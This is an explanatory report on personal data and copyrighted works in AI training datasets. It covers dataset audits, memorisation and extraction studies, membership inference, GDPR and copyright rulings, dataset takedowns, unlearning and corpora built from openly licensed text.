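An opt-out registry covers works, so it would not help the neighbour named in the gardener's post. The neighbour has a claim under the GDPR, but its practical importance depends on how much personal information corpora contain and how much of it models reproduce.

### What the CommonPool audit found

CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images, comes from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Its builders published a table of links and captions, and users run a script to download the images from the original sites.

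For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool in April 2025. It is a random 0.1% of the full dataset, or 12.8 million samples, which is still too many to check by hand. They used software to read the text inside images and to flag names and identity numbers, then checked flagged samples by eye because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers.

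The samples included credit cards with visible security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed. Another 142 samples linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation. About a quarter of those came from news sites, whose subjects may have agreed to appear in an article but probably not to have their data used to train a model.

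The audit's résumé estimate began with a keyword search that returned 3,770 images. Of these, 3,634 could still be downloaded, and 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't an obvious fake. Hong and colleagues then looked each person up and kept only those whose online profile or press coverage matched at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year. That left 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full set. The true number is probably higher, because the method missed résumés in other languages and people without public profiles. Some résumés disclosed a disability, and some included other people's personal data, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children or the contact details of referees.

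Copies make documents containing personal data hard to withdraw. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a military document posted by a social media account in its owner's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post wouldn't have removed that copy.

CommonPool's builders tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. To test this, the auditors ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and checked by hand those in which the builders' tool had detected no face. They found 854 images of real people, which suggests that 100 to 119 million images in the full set show unblurred faces. Most of these faces are tiny, so far fewer people are recognisable, but some of the images were clear. Blurring also doesn't remove names from captions, and the builders hadn't tried to strip names or identity numbers from the text.

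In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that the Pile, a text corpus, contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and about 300,000 North American phone numbers. They searched for patterns of characters and checked samples of the results by hand. About 77% of the apparent email addresses were real, but only 22% of the apparent phone numbers without a country code were. Deleting every apparent phone number of that kind would therefore mostly remove other things, such as part numbers.

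### What trained models repeat

A model may retain very little of the personal data in its training corpus. Researchers call the retention of training text "memorisation" and its recovery from the model "extraction". *The Secret Sharer* (2018) looked for memorisation in small models, each trained on the emails of one Enron employee who had sent secrets such as credit card numbers. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 using only its output, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026). *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that by 2023 researchers had also extracted verbatim training text from ChatGPT.

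The Enron emails are still a standard test because they contain real people's details and researchers know which models were trained on them. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) collected 315,000 outputs from seven models trained on the Pile, the largest with 6 billion parameters. They checked every email address and phone number in the outputs against the Enron part of the Pile. Most were invented. In one set-up, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per run, of which 27 were real Enron addresses. The number of real addresses may be somewhat higher, because the check didn't cover the rest of the Pile.

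Over all the runs, the models produced 1,843 of the 86,689 Enron addresses and 1,091 of the 27,262 phone numbers. Larger models leaked more. Among models that differed only in size, one with 160 million parameters gave 6 real addresses per run and one with 1.4 billion gave 263. The number of times a detail occurred in the training data made an even bigger difference:

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
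|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–5 | 125 of 39,037 (0.3%) | 199 of 12,889 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

### Repetition and deduplication

A model learns to predict an ordinary sentence partly from similar sentences in the corpus. Similar text is almost no help in predicting a phone number, so a model can usually learn one only from repeated copies.

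How often a model reproduces a passage grows much faster than the number of copies in its training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a passage occurring ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. They did not establish why the increase is so steep.

Removing repeated passages from training data usually greatly reduces how much of it a model reproduces. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 without its repeated passages emitted about one-twentieth as much training text as a model trained on the original C4. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) had already reported a tenfold reduction.

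Deduplication does not always reduce memorisation much. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), it cut memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, but didn't help with those that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the software misses some near-copies. The reduction was also slight for the Pythia models in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), perhaps because the deduplicated versions were trained on their smaller corpus one and a half times. Dataset builders who deliberately repeat favoured sources may therefore undo part of the protection.

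Deduplication also works poorly on short personal details. The method in the C4 comparison removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, and an email address is much shorter. An address at the foot of fifty different messages can therefore survive, although it is the kind of detail that models memorise. Builders have to find and mask such details separately. Even that may not be enough, since Hong and colleagues cite work in which removing some personal information led a model to memorise more of what was left.

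### Memorised or guessed

Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia models the text that came before 483 pieces of personal information in the Pile. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, produced the exact address or number in 13.6% of cases, and the smallest did so in 2.7%. A correct answer isn't always memorized. If a page names Jane Smith and her employer, a model can guess her work address without having seen it.

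*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) argues that most reported leaks are guesses of this kind. The researchers tested models trained on mC4 in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address or phone number appeared in the prompt. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. On average, the prompt contained 90% of the email address when the model got it right and 50% when it got it wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number. When the researchers excluded prompts that gave away much of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero.

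The Enron results need the same scrutiny. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) left out addresses at enron.com because nearly all consist of a first name, a dot and a surname, but Makhlouf and colleagues kept them. Enron's staff probably account for many of the most repeated addresses, so guessing from names may explain part of the steep rise for email addresses in the table. It can't easily explain the equally steep rise for phone numbers, which nobody can work out from a name.

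Models therefore do memorise some personal details, mainly those that recur often. Luo and colleagues' test can also undercount memorisation, because it would discard Jane Smith's address if the model could guess it, even though the model may also have memorised it. Her address is equally exposed in both cases. The person asking is worse off with a guess, because the output does not show which 27 addresses are real and which 1,600 are invented.

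Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, offer a better way to separate memorization from prediction, by also testing the model on comparable text that it can't have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much stronger evidence of memorization than a short one.

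They applied the same idea to Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model trained on Books3, by comparing each book with a later one by the same author. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. Much of what a model has memorised is still practically out of reach. If it produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is:

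1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Some of the memorised passages have a probability of around 10⁻²¹ of appearing in any one attempt. Someone sending a thousand requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Both models are well behind today's leading systems, whose developers don't release the training data needed for this comparison. Since larger models memorise more, the older results don't justify much confidence that newer models leak less. Developers may have improved their filters, but outsiders can't easily tell.

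### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A person who wants to complain that a model was trained on their text first has to show that the developer used it, and the model may never repeat it. Researchers use membership inference to try to determine whether a text was in the training data even when the model doesn't reproduce it. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that a model is better at predicting text it was trained on.

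That theory works poorly for large corpora. Most documents appear only once or a few times among billions, so each has little effect on the model. Ordinary language is also repetitive. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can easily predict a conventional text without having seen it. The model may assign a higher probability to a standard cover letter it has not seen than to a strange poem from its training data.

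Researchers usually score these methods by the chance that they rank a random training text above a random unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.50. Kandpal and colleagues found scores as high as 0.90 for heavily repeated passages but close to 0.50 for passages that occurred once. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on text containing email addresses, and they scored between 0.50 and 0.60. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers flipped any score below 0.50 to the same distance above it.

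Ke and colleagues correct for predictability. For each token, they take the surprisal, which is higher when the model gave the token a lower probability, and subtract a fraction of the surprisal expected given the model's uncertainty at that point. A well-predicted token then counts as evidence that the text was in the training data only where the next token was hard to predict. This improved average scores by at most 3.5%, which is useful to researchers but not enough to settle a complaint about one blog post.

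Pooling evidence over a whole book or paper is more promising. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) split each document into passages and combine several membership signals for each one. They then pool the passages with a formula that lets a few strong ones count heavily, where a plain average would dilute them, and compare the document's score with those of documents known to be outside the training data. Someone checking many suspect titles can also limit the expected share of accusations that are false, which would matter to a court or regulator.

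To use this method, an auditor needs the probability the model assigned to each token, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. The auditor also needs some documents whose training status is known, perhaps with the developer's help, and unseen documents that resemble the suspect ones. Suitable comparison documents are hard to find. The method's original test on books treats 105 books published by 2021 as probable training data and 60 from 2023 as unseen, so a method could score well partly by telling older books from newer ones. Pooling evidence can also do little for a person who appears in only one sentence.

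### Legitimate interest or consent

The GDPR offers six legal grounds for using personal data. For web corpora, the dispute is about two of them, consent and legitimate interests. Consent would require agreement from everyone the text identifies. Developers prefer legitimate interests, which requires that the aim is lawful, that the data is needed to achieve it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the aim.

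Developers can argue that they want a model to learn language, not facts about particular people, and that asking everyone for consent is impossible. Hong and colleagues reply that the balance of interests may well go against developers, because people who posted résumés before 2022 could hardly have expected this use, and it is difficult to see why a general model needs 136,000 of them. Under the GDPR, a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using sensitive information, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The developer also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't cover the child in the hospital bed, whose condition someone else published.

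A strict consent rule would make almost any web corpus unlawful in the EU. That is a reason to examine legitimate interests closely as an alternative legal basis, but it doesn't show that developers meet the conditions for relying on it.

In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, accepted in principle that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI models on personal data. The developer's interest must be weighed against people's rights case by case. Relevant factors include where the data came from, whether people knew it was online, and what the developer did to protect them, such as excluding sensitive sites or offering an easy opt-out. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase the dataset or the model.

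The opinion also makes the extraction experiments legally relevant. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, by means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. A model that readily produces hundreds of real Enron addresses would be unlikely to meet that standard. A passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear should matter much less, so Cooper and colleagues' distinction between memorised and realistically extractable text could help regulators apply the test.

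The best-known decisions since then concern Meta's plan to train on public posts by adults in the EU. The privacy group noyb argued that Meta needed opt-in consent. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission let the plan go ahead after Meta improved its notices and its objection form. Two days later the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the plan. In a preliminary assessment, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. Neither decision settles the position of developers that crawl the open web. Unlike Meta, which can notify its users, these developers usually have no way to reach the people on the pages they collect.

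In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, subject to the existing balancing test and an unconditional right to object. The amendment would also allow some sensitive data to remain if developers had tried to avoid it. If the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, legitimate interests would become a safer legal basis for developers.

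### Objecting to Meta's 2026 terms

When a company relies on legitimate interests, the right to object is a person's main form of control. One example is the October 2026 dispute over new Meta terms that let the company use content from websites connected to business accounts to develop and train its products. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reports that after protests from artists and small businesses, Meta postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November. It also deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products, although the new wording is still broad.

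People in the EU and UK can object through a form in Meta's privacy centre, which asks for their reasons. Meta emailed at least two Instagram users to say it had approved their objections. Cole, whose accounts are American, could see the option only when her connection appeared to come from London or Belgium, and even then the form said it was available only in certain regions.

People would not need this objection form if the GDPR required explicit consent, as Cole says it does. The form asks for reasons because, under the current rules, people generally have to object on grounds related to their own situation. A company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to keep processing the data. It is unclear whether an objection made through an Instagram account covers everything on a connected website. An artist's site may also show a client's name and photograph, and the client has a separate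 right to object but may never hear of the terms. Like any opt-out, an objection does not change models already trained, which would need retraining or some form of unlearning.

### "It was already public"

The usual defence of using personal data this way is that anyone could already read it. This argument has some force, since a model that repeats a politician's office number reveals nothing new, and the Cologne court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts. California and Oregon privacy laws go further and exempt information that people have lawfully made available to the public. The GDPR has no such general exemption.

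Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool can't qualify even under the American laws, because a company needs a reasonable basis for believing that the person made the information public, and a crawler can't distinguish a deliberate announcement from a leaked passport. This is their interpretation of the statutes, not a court's, and it is too broad for the collection as a whole, since their sample contains about 113,000 captions or images naming celebrities, many of which probably would qualify. Their argument is much stronger for the passports and medical details.

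The defence also fails to account for how easily people can find public data. A résumé on a forgotten website is public but hard to find, which protects its owner until someone adds it to a searchable collection that people download millions of times. The owner may later take it down, but CommonPool keeps the captions of images that no longer load. Contextual integrity explains why people object to this even when they posted the material themselves, since training a model is not part of the purpose of a job application.

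People whose personal data appears in web-scale datasets often didn't post it themselves. When someone found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and asked for their removal, one of LAION-5B's makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, since the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images".

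## Copyright rulings, takedowns and the copies that remain

People who find their work in a dataset can sue whoever copied it or ask the host to take it down. Authors have won large sums in court, and hosts have deleted several well-known datasets. Neither the payments nor the deletions have much effect on copies that other people hold or on models already trained on the text.

### Bought books and pirated books

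In August 2024 three American authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes where the copies came from. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from the pirate site LibGen that June. The company took at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying printed books, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Contractors cut the books apart, scanned them and threw them away.

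Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books it had bought, since each scan merely replaced a paper copy. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had planned to keep everything "forever", including books it had decided not to train on, so Alsup rejected the argument that training excused the downloads.

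Anthropic benefited considerably because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Alsup assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the books, but software filtered what reached the public. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he also refused to count against Anthropic the competition from an "explosion" of new works that models might help people write.

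The ruling did not depend on whether authors had consented. Neither a novelist whose book Anthropic bought second-hand nor one whose book came from LibGen had agreed to anything, but only the second had a claim that survived.

Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case brought by thirteen authors against Meta. He also ruled for the developer on training but gave much less weight to piracy. Meta had downloaded the books from pirate libraries after giving up on licensing them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains that he considered the downloading relevant to bad faith but thought it didn't "move the needle". He treated it as part of the training, whereas Alsup had judged the pirated library as a separate use.

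Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. A model could reproduce the book, but Meta's model produced no meaningful amount of the authors' text. The authors could lose licence fees for training, but he held that they had no legal right to that market (Alsup had rejected the same argument). The third harm was market dilution, in which a model generates large numbers of competing books that don't copy the originals. For example, a reader who can generate a passable romance in a minute may buy fewer romances. Chhabria called market dilution highly relevant, but the authors had hardly argued it. *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that he showed later plaintiffs how to argue it.

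The judge said plainly that Meta had won little. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on a blog that follows these lawsuits, quotes his view that training without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances", so companies will generally have to pay. A future plaintiff will need sales figures to establish whether market dilution is a real effect.

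### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded. Some of those copies were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration. Owners of books left off the list get nothing from the settlement but can still sue.

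Each listed work earns about $3,000, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 but a small fraction of the $150,000 maximum. By April 2026, people had claimed 91.3% of the works. If their contract is still in force, the author and publisher split the money equally by default, which many authors resent. The Writer Beware blog's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates that Bloomsbury could receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles. At least three parties filed appeals in August: two law firms seeking a share of the fees, and an author who objects, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits.

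Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of these works. One objector asked for the models to be deleted too, but the judge considered that beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic states that it did not use any part of LibGen or the second pirate library to train any model it released commercially. Alsup had found that it trained various models on portions of both, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement only if it never released those models commercially. The statement does not mention Books3, and the class covers only books from the other two collections.

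After the settlement, the argument that developers can't ask authors because nobody could find them all looks weak for commercially published books. The administrator sent notices covering 99.5% of the works to 506,194 potential rights holders, not counting notices returned as undeliverable. It estimates its costs, including claims processing, at about $15 million, or $31 a work. But registered books with identifying numbers are the easiest case, and the prospect of $3,000 a title gave their owners a reason to reply.

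The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the case ended without setting the precedent the industry feared.

### The first appeals ruling

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026 and went against the developer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had sued ROSS, a small rival that used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to build a competing search tool. EFF cites the case as a warning about refused licences. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

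Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. They based their questions on headnotes because that was easy, but "ease is not a justification for copying", and ROSS could have written the questions from the opinions, which are free to use. ROSS's users never saw a headnote, but the court held that this made little difference because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

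That sentence could be a problem for other developers, because Alsup had found that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, though at greater expense. But he thought the training was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the original books, while ROSS's use was barely transformative. The appeals court's rulings also don't bind courts in California. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, but lawyers expected parties in generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. In early November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled.

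When ROSS was trying to get access to Westlaw, one of its employees posed as a lawyer in solo practice to ask about an account. Brinsa reports that the court thought such conduct also weighed against ROSS, to whatever extent good faith still matters.

### Opt-outs and memorised lyrics in Europe

European cases have mostly concerned statutory exceptions. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, a German photographer sued the non-profit behind LAION-5B, which had downloaded his picture from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in plain English, forbade automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim because LAION was doing scientific research, for which EU law allows no opt-out. The court did not have to decide whether a plain-language refusal counts as machine-readable, but said it might well, since software can now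 understand one.

In December 2025, the appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, but disagreed about the refusal. It held that the general exception for text and data mining protected LAION as well, because nobody had shown that software could reliably act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION made the copy. A notice at the foot of the gardener's blog would probably have failed for the same reason. The court did not decide whether the same words would work today.

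Two other European courts disagreed about whether a model can itself be a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could recite. It held that lyrics memorised in the model are reproductions and that the mining exception doesn't cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' argument that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. Both are first-instance decisions. They conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had examples of ChatGPT reciting the lyrics, while Getty's claim did not depend on memorisation. Under the Munich court's reasoning, extraction experiments like those on *The Da Vinci Code* could become evidence of infringement.

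### Five removals

Most people who want their work out of a dataset never go to court. They ask the host.

| Dataset | Who complained | What happened | When | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group | The Eye deleted its copy | August 2023, nearly three years after release | Private copies, torrents and corpora that include it |
| LAION-5B | Researchers at Stanford | Its makers withdrew all of it, then reissued it without 2,236 links | Withdrawn December 2023, reissued August 2024 | Earlier downloads and models trained on them |
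| Scrape of 12.6 million AO3 works | OTW and fan writers | Hugging Face disabled access | April 2025 | Copies that fans reported on other sites |
| One million Bluesky posts | Users of the social network | The uploader deleted the dataset and apologised | November 2024, within about a day of the first press report | Larger collections that other people then uploaded |
| News articles in Common Crawl | The New York Times, Rights Alliance and other publishers | Common Crawl hid the pages in its search tools and left them out of later crawls | After requests from 2023 onwards | The archived articles |

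The speed of these removals had little to do with the strength of the legal claims. The Bluesky posts came from a feed that the network offers to everyone, and the Hugging Face librarian who published them took them down mainly because people were angry. He wrote that he had violated principles of transparency and consent. Within days, others uploaded larger sets, including one with two million posts. The legal claim over Books3, which contained pirated novels, was far stronger, but that collection stayed up for years.

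Only the child abuse material led anyone to withdraw a whole dataset because of a tiny part of it. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could not lawfully look at the images, so he compared their digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images and had specialists in Canada check possible matches. He reported 3,226 suspected items, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. LAION took the dataset down at once and worked with child-protection groups for eight months before reissuing it. It removed about one in every 2.5 million links.

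LAION also published data that let other people compare their own copies with the cleaned version and delete the entries LAION had removed. This was an unusually good idea, since most takedowns offer earlier downloaders no help in correcting their copies, but it works only if those people choose to do it.

The dispute over Common Crawl is about whether it removed articles at all. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that articles whose publishers had asked for removal were still in the archive, although its search tool showed no trace of them. Common Crawl had told Rights Alliance that the removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete, yet none of the archive's content files seemed to have changed since 2016. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, said that it cannot edit its files after publication. That explains why the files hadn't changed, but not the percentages,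 unless they referred to the search index, and a publisher would hardly have read them that way. Common Crawl could presumably replace old files with edited ones, at some expense. It has a reasonable case for keeping a historical archive complete, but it should have made that case to the publishers when they first asked.

### How withdrawn datasets live on

Anthropic downloaded Books3 about two and a half years before The Eye took it down. The takedown did not affect Anthropic's copy, which The Eye had no control over. A lawsuit can reach private copies, but only those held by the company being sued.

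Researchers have followed this problem most closely in image datasets. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about a thousand papers that cited three datasets of pictures of people for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M had withdrawn those two datasets in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Both remained available through derived datasets, which other researchers had made by cropping, cleaning or relabelling the images, and papers continued to use the data. The creators had said little about why they withdrew the data or whether anyone should still use it, so some later users may not have known there was a problem.

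In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Frances Corry and colleagues (2022) proposed that the owners of a withdrawn dataset publish their reasons, say what users should do with existing copies, and list the dataset in a central register. A register would help careful researchers, but it wouldn't have stopped the people who re-uploaded Bluesky posts out of spite.

Text corpora are harder to trace than derived image sets, which often keep the original's name. BookCorpus remained available after its withdrawal partly because other people downloaded the books again. But good records make a partial clean-up possible. Someone used the consent table in the Pile's paper to make a version without the five lowest-graded components, including Books3, and posted it on Hugging Face alongside older copies of the full collection.

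### What deletion does to a trained model

Deleting a corpus does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Training on millions of passages adjusted the same parameters, and nobody can isolate and remove the effect of one person's writing.

The sure way to remove a text from a model is to retrain the model without it. Meta reported using about 7 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised much of *The Da Vinci Code*. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that is $14 million, which no company will spend to remove one blog post. But developers regularly train new models, and could leave out of each one everything people had asked them to remove since the last. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission went further and made Everalbum, a photo app that had built face recognition from its users' pictures, delete its models.

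Machine unlearning aims to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on a passage, with less computation than retraining would take. Ordinary training lowers the model's error on a passage, and the simplest unlearning method reverses this procedure to raise it. Other methods also train on text the model should keep, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities.

In *MUSE*, Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods stopped the models from reciting passages and, to varying degrees, from answering questions about them. But many also damaged the models' general abilities, and the damage grew with successive removal requests. All but one also left clear signs of whether a text had been in the training data, such as unusually poor predictions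 of a famous novel that someone had tried to remove.

Suppressed text can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed unlearned models by rounding their numbers, as people routinely do to run a model on a cheaper computer. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding to four bits. This is probably because the methods change each number so little that rounding often undoes the change. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that were not in the retraining data. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

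These tests used models much smaller than today's best, and methods may have improved since. The results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can compress or retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent others from doing either, and can also block passages in the model's output, as Anthropic's filters did. A filter may be enough for a novelist who fears that a chatbot will reproduce the book, but it doesn't help one who didn't want the book used to train a model.

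## Experiments with models trained only on permitted text

Since nobody can reliably remove a text from a finished model, a developer who wants to respect refusals has to leave the text out before training starts. Researchers can measure what this costs. They train one model on all the text they have and another on permitted text only, give both the same tests, and subtract:

gap = score of the model trained on all the text − score of the model trained on permitted text

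*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained only on permitted text and one trained without that restriction. The gap measures the effect of the restriction only if the two models are otherwise identical, and most published comparisons don't meet that condition.

The gap also depends on what counts as permission. Some builders keep only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. Others keep everything except text from sites that have opted out, which is a much weaker rule.

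### Open licences and false labels

The Common Pile, EleutherAI's successor to the Pile, follows the stricter rule. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years assembling its 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accept a licence only if it lets anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose. This allows licences that require credit but excludes those that forbid commercial use or modified versions. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a similar collection centred on Dutch, gives a reason why a ban on modified versions matters: training arguably transforms a text into part of the model.

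Many of the open licences attached to text online are false. People often repost other people's work under terms they have no right to grant, which *The Common Pile v0.1* calls "license laundering". For example, Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, hosts a copy of Hacker News. The forum has no open licence, so whoever uploaded the copy could not grant one. The Common Pile therefore excludes it, although an earlier collection of supposedly open text included Hacker News conversations.

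Nobody can check 8 terabytes document by document, so the builders looked for sources where the rights holder had supplied the licence. They picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where the licence covered everything. If the gardener had put an open licence on the blog, the search could have found it, but the blog would almost certainly have been too small to be included in the final list.

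Dataset builders disagree about which licence labels to trust. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens, most of it in the public domain. It includes scientific papers from OpenAlex, a catalogue that records licences, and transcripts of about two million videos from the YouTube Commons collection. The Common Pile's builders rejected both sources because they weren't confident that the licences came from the copyright holders. They also say that Common Corpus lacks full licence information for each document. Langlais and colleagues say they recorded a source address and licence for the vast majority of the corpus.

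### Openly licensed text against ordinary web text

In the fairest comparison of the Common Pile with other corpora, its builders trained identical small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each corpus. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus, on every benchmark, and beat the model trained on the original Pile on all but two. But the model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, was best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model led on exam questions and school science, and did clearly worse on everyday common sense.

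The builders then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's Llama 1, on more than half the tests, and was far ahead on code. The second was competitive with Llama 2. Both did relatively badly on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues, and the first also lagged on PIQA, which covers practical tasks.

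The Comma models' match with Llama doesn't rule out a loss of performance from using only openly licensed text. Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and the Comma team could use two more years of research on filtering and mixing text. The small-model experiment avoids this problem, and there training on unlicensed web text gave better results on most tests. Qwen3 8B, a contemporary model from Alibaba, also beat both Comma models on most tests. But it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 to 36 times as many as the Comma models, so that comparison can't separate the effect of using only permitted text from the effect of using less text.

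A shortage of writing by amateurs may explain the weakness in common sense. The Common Pile paper cites research in which HellaSwag scores depended most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. The dataset has little of this text because amateurs rarely attach a licence to what they write.

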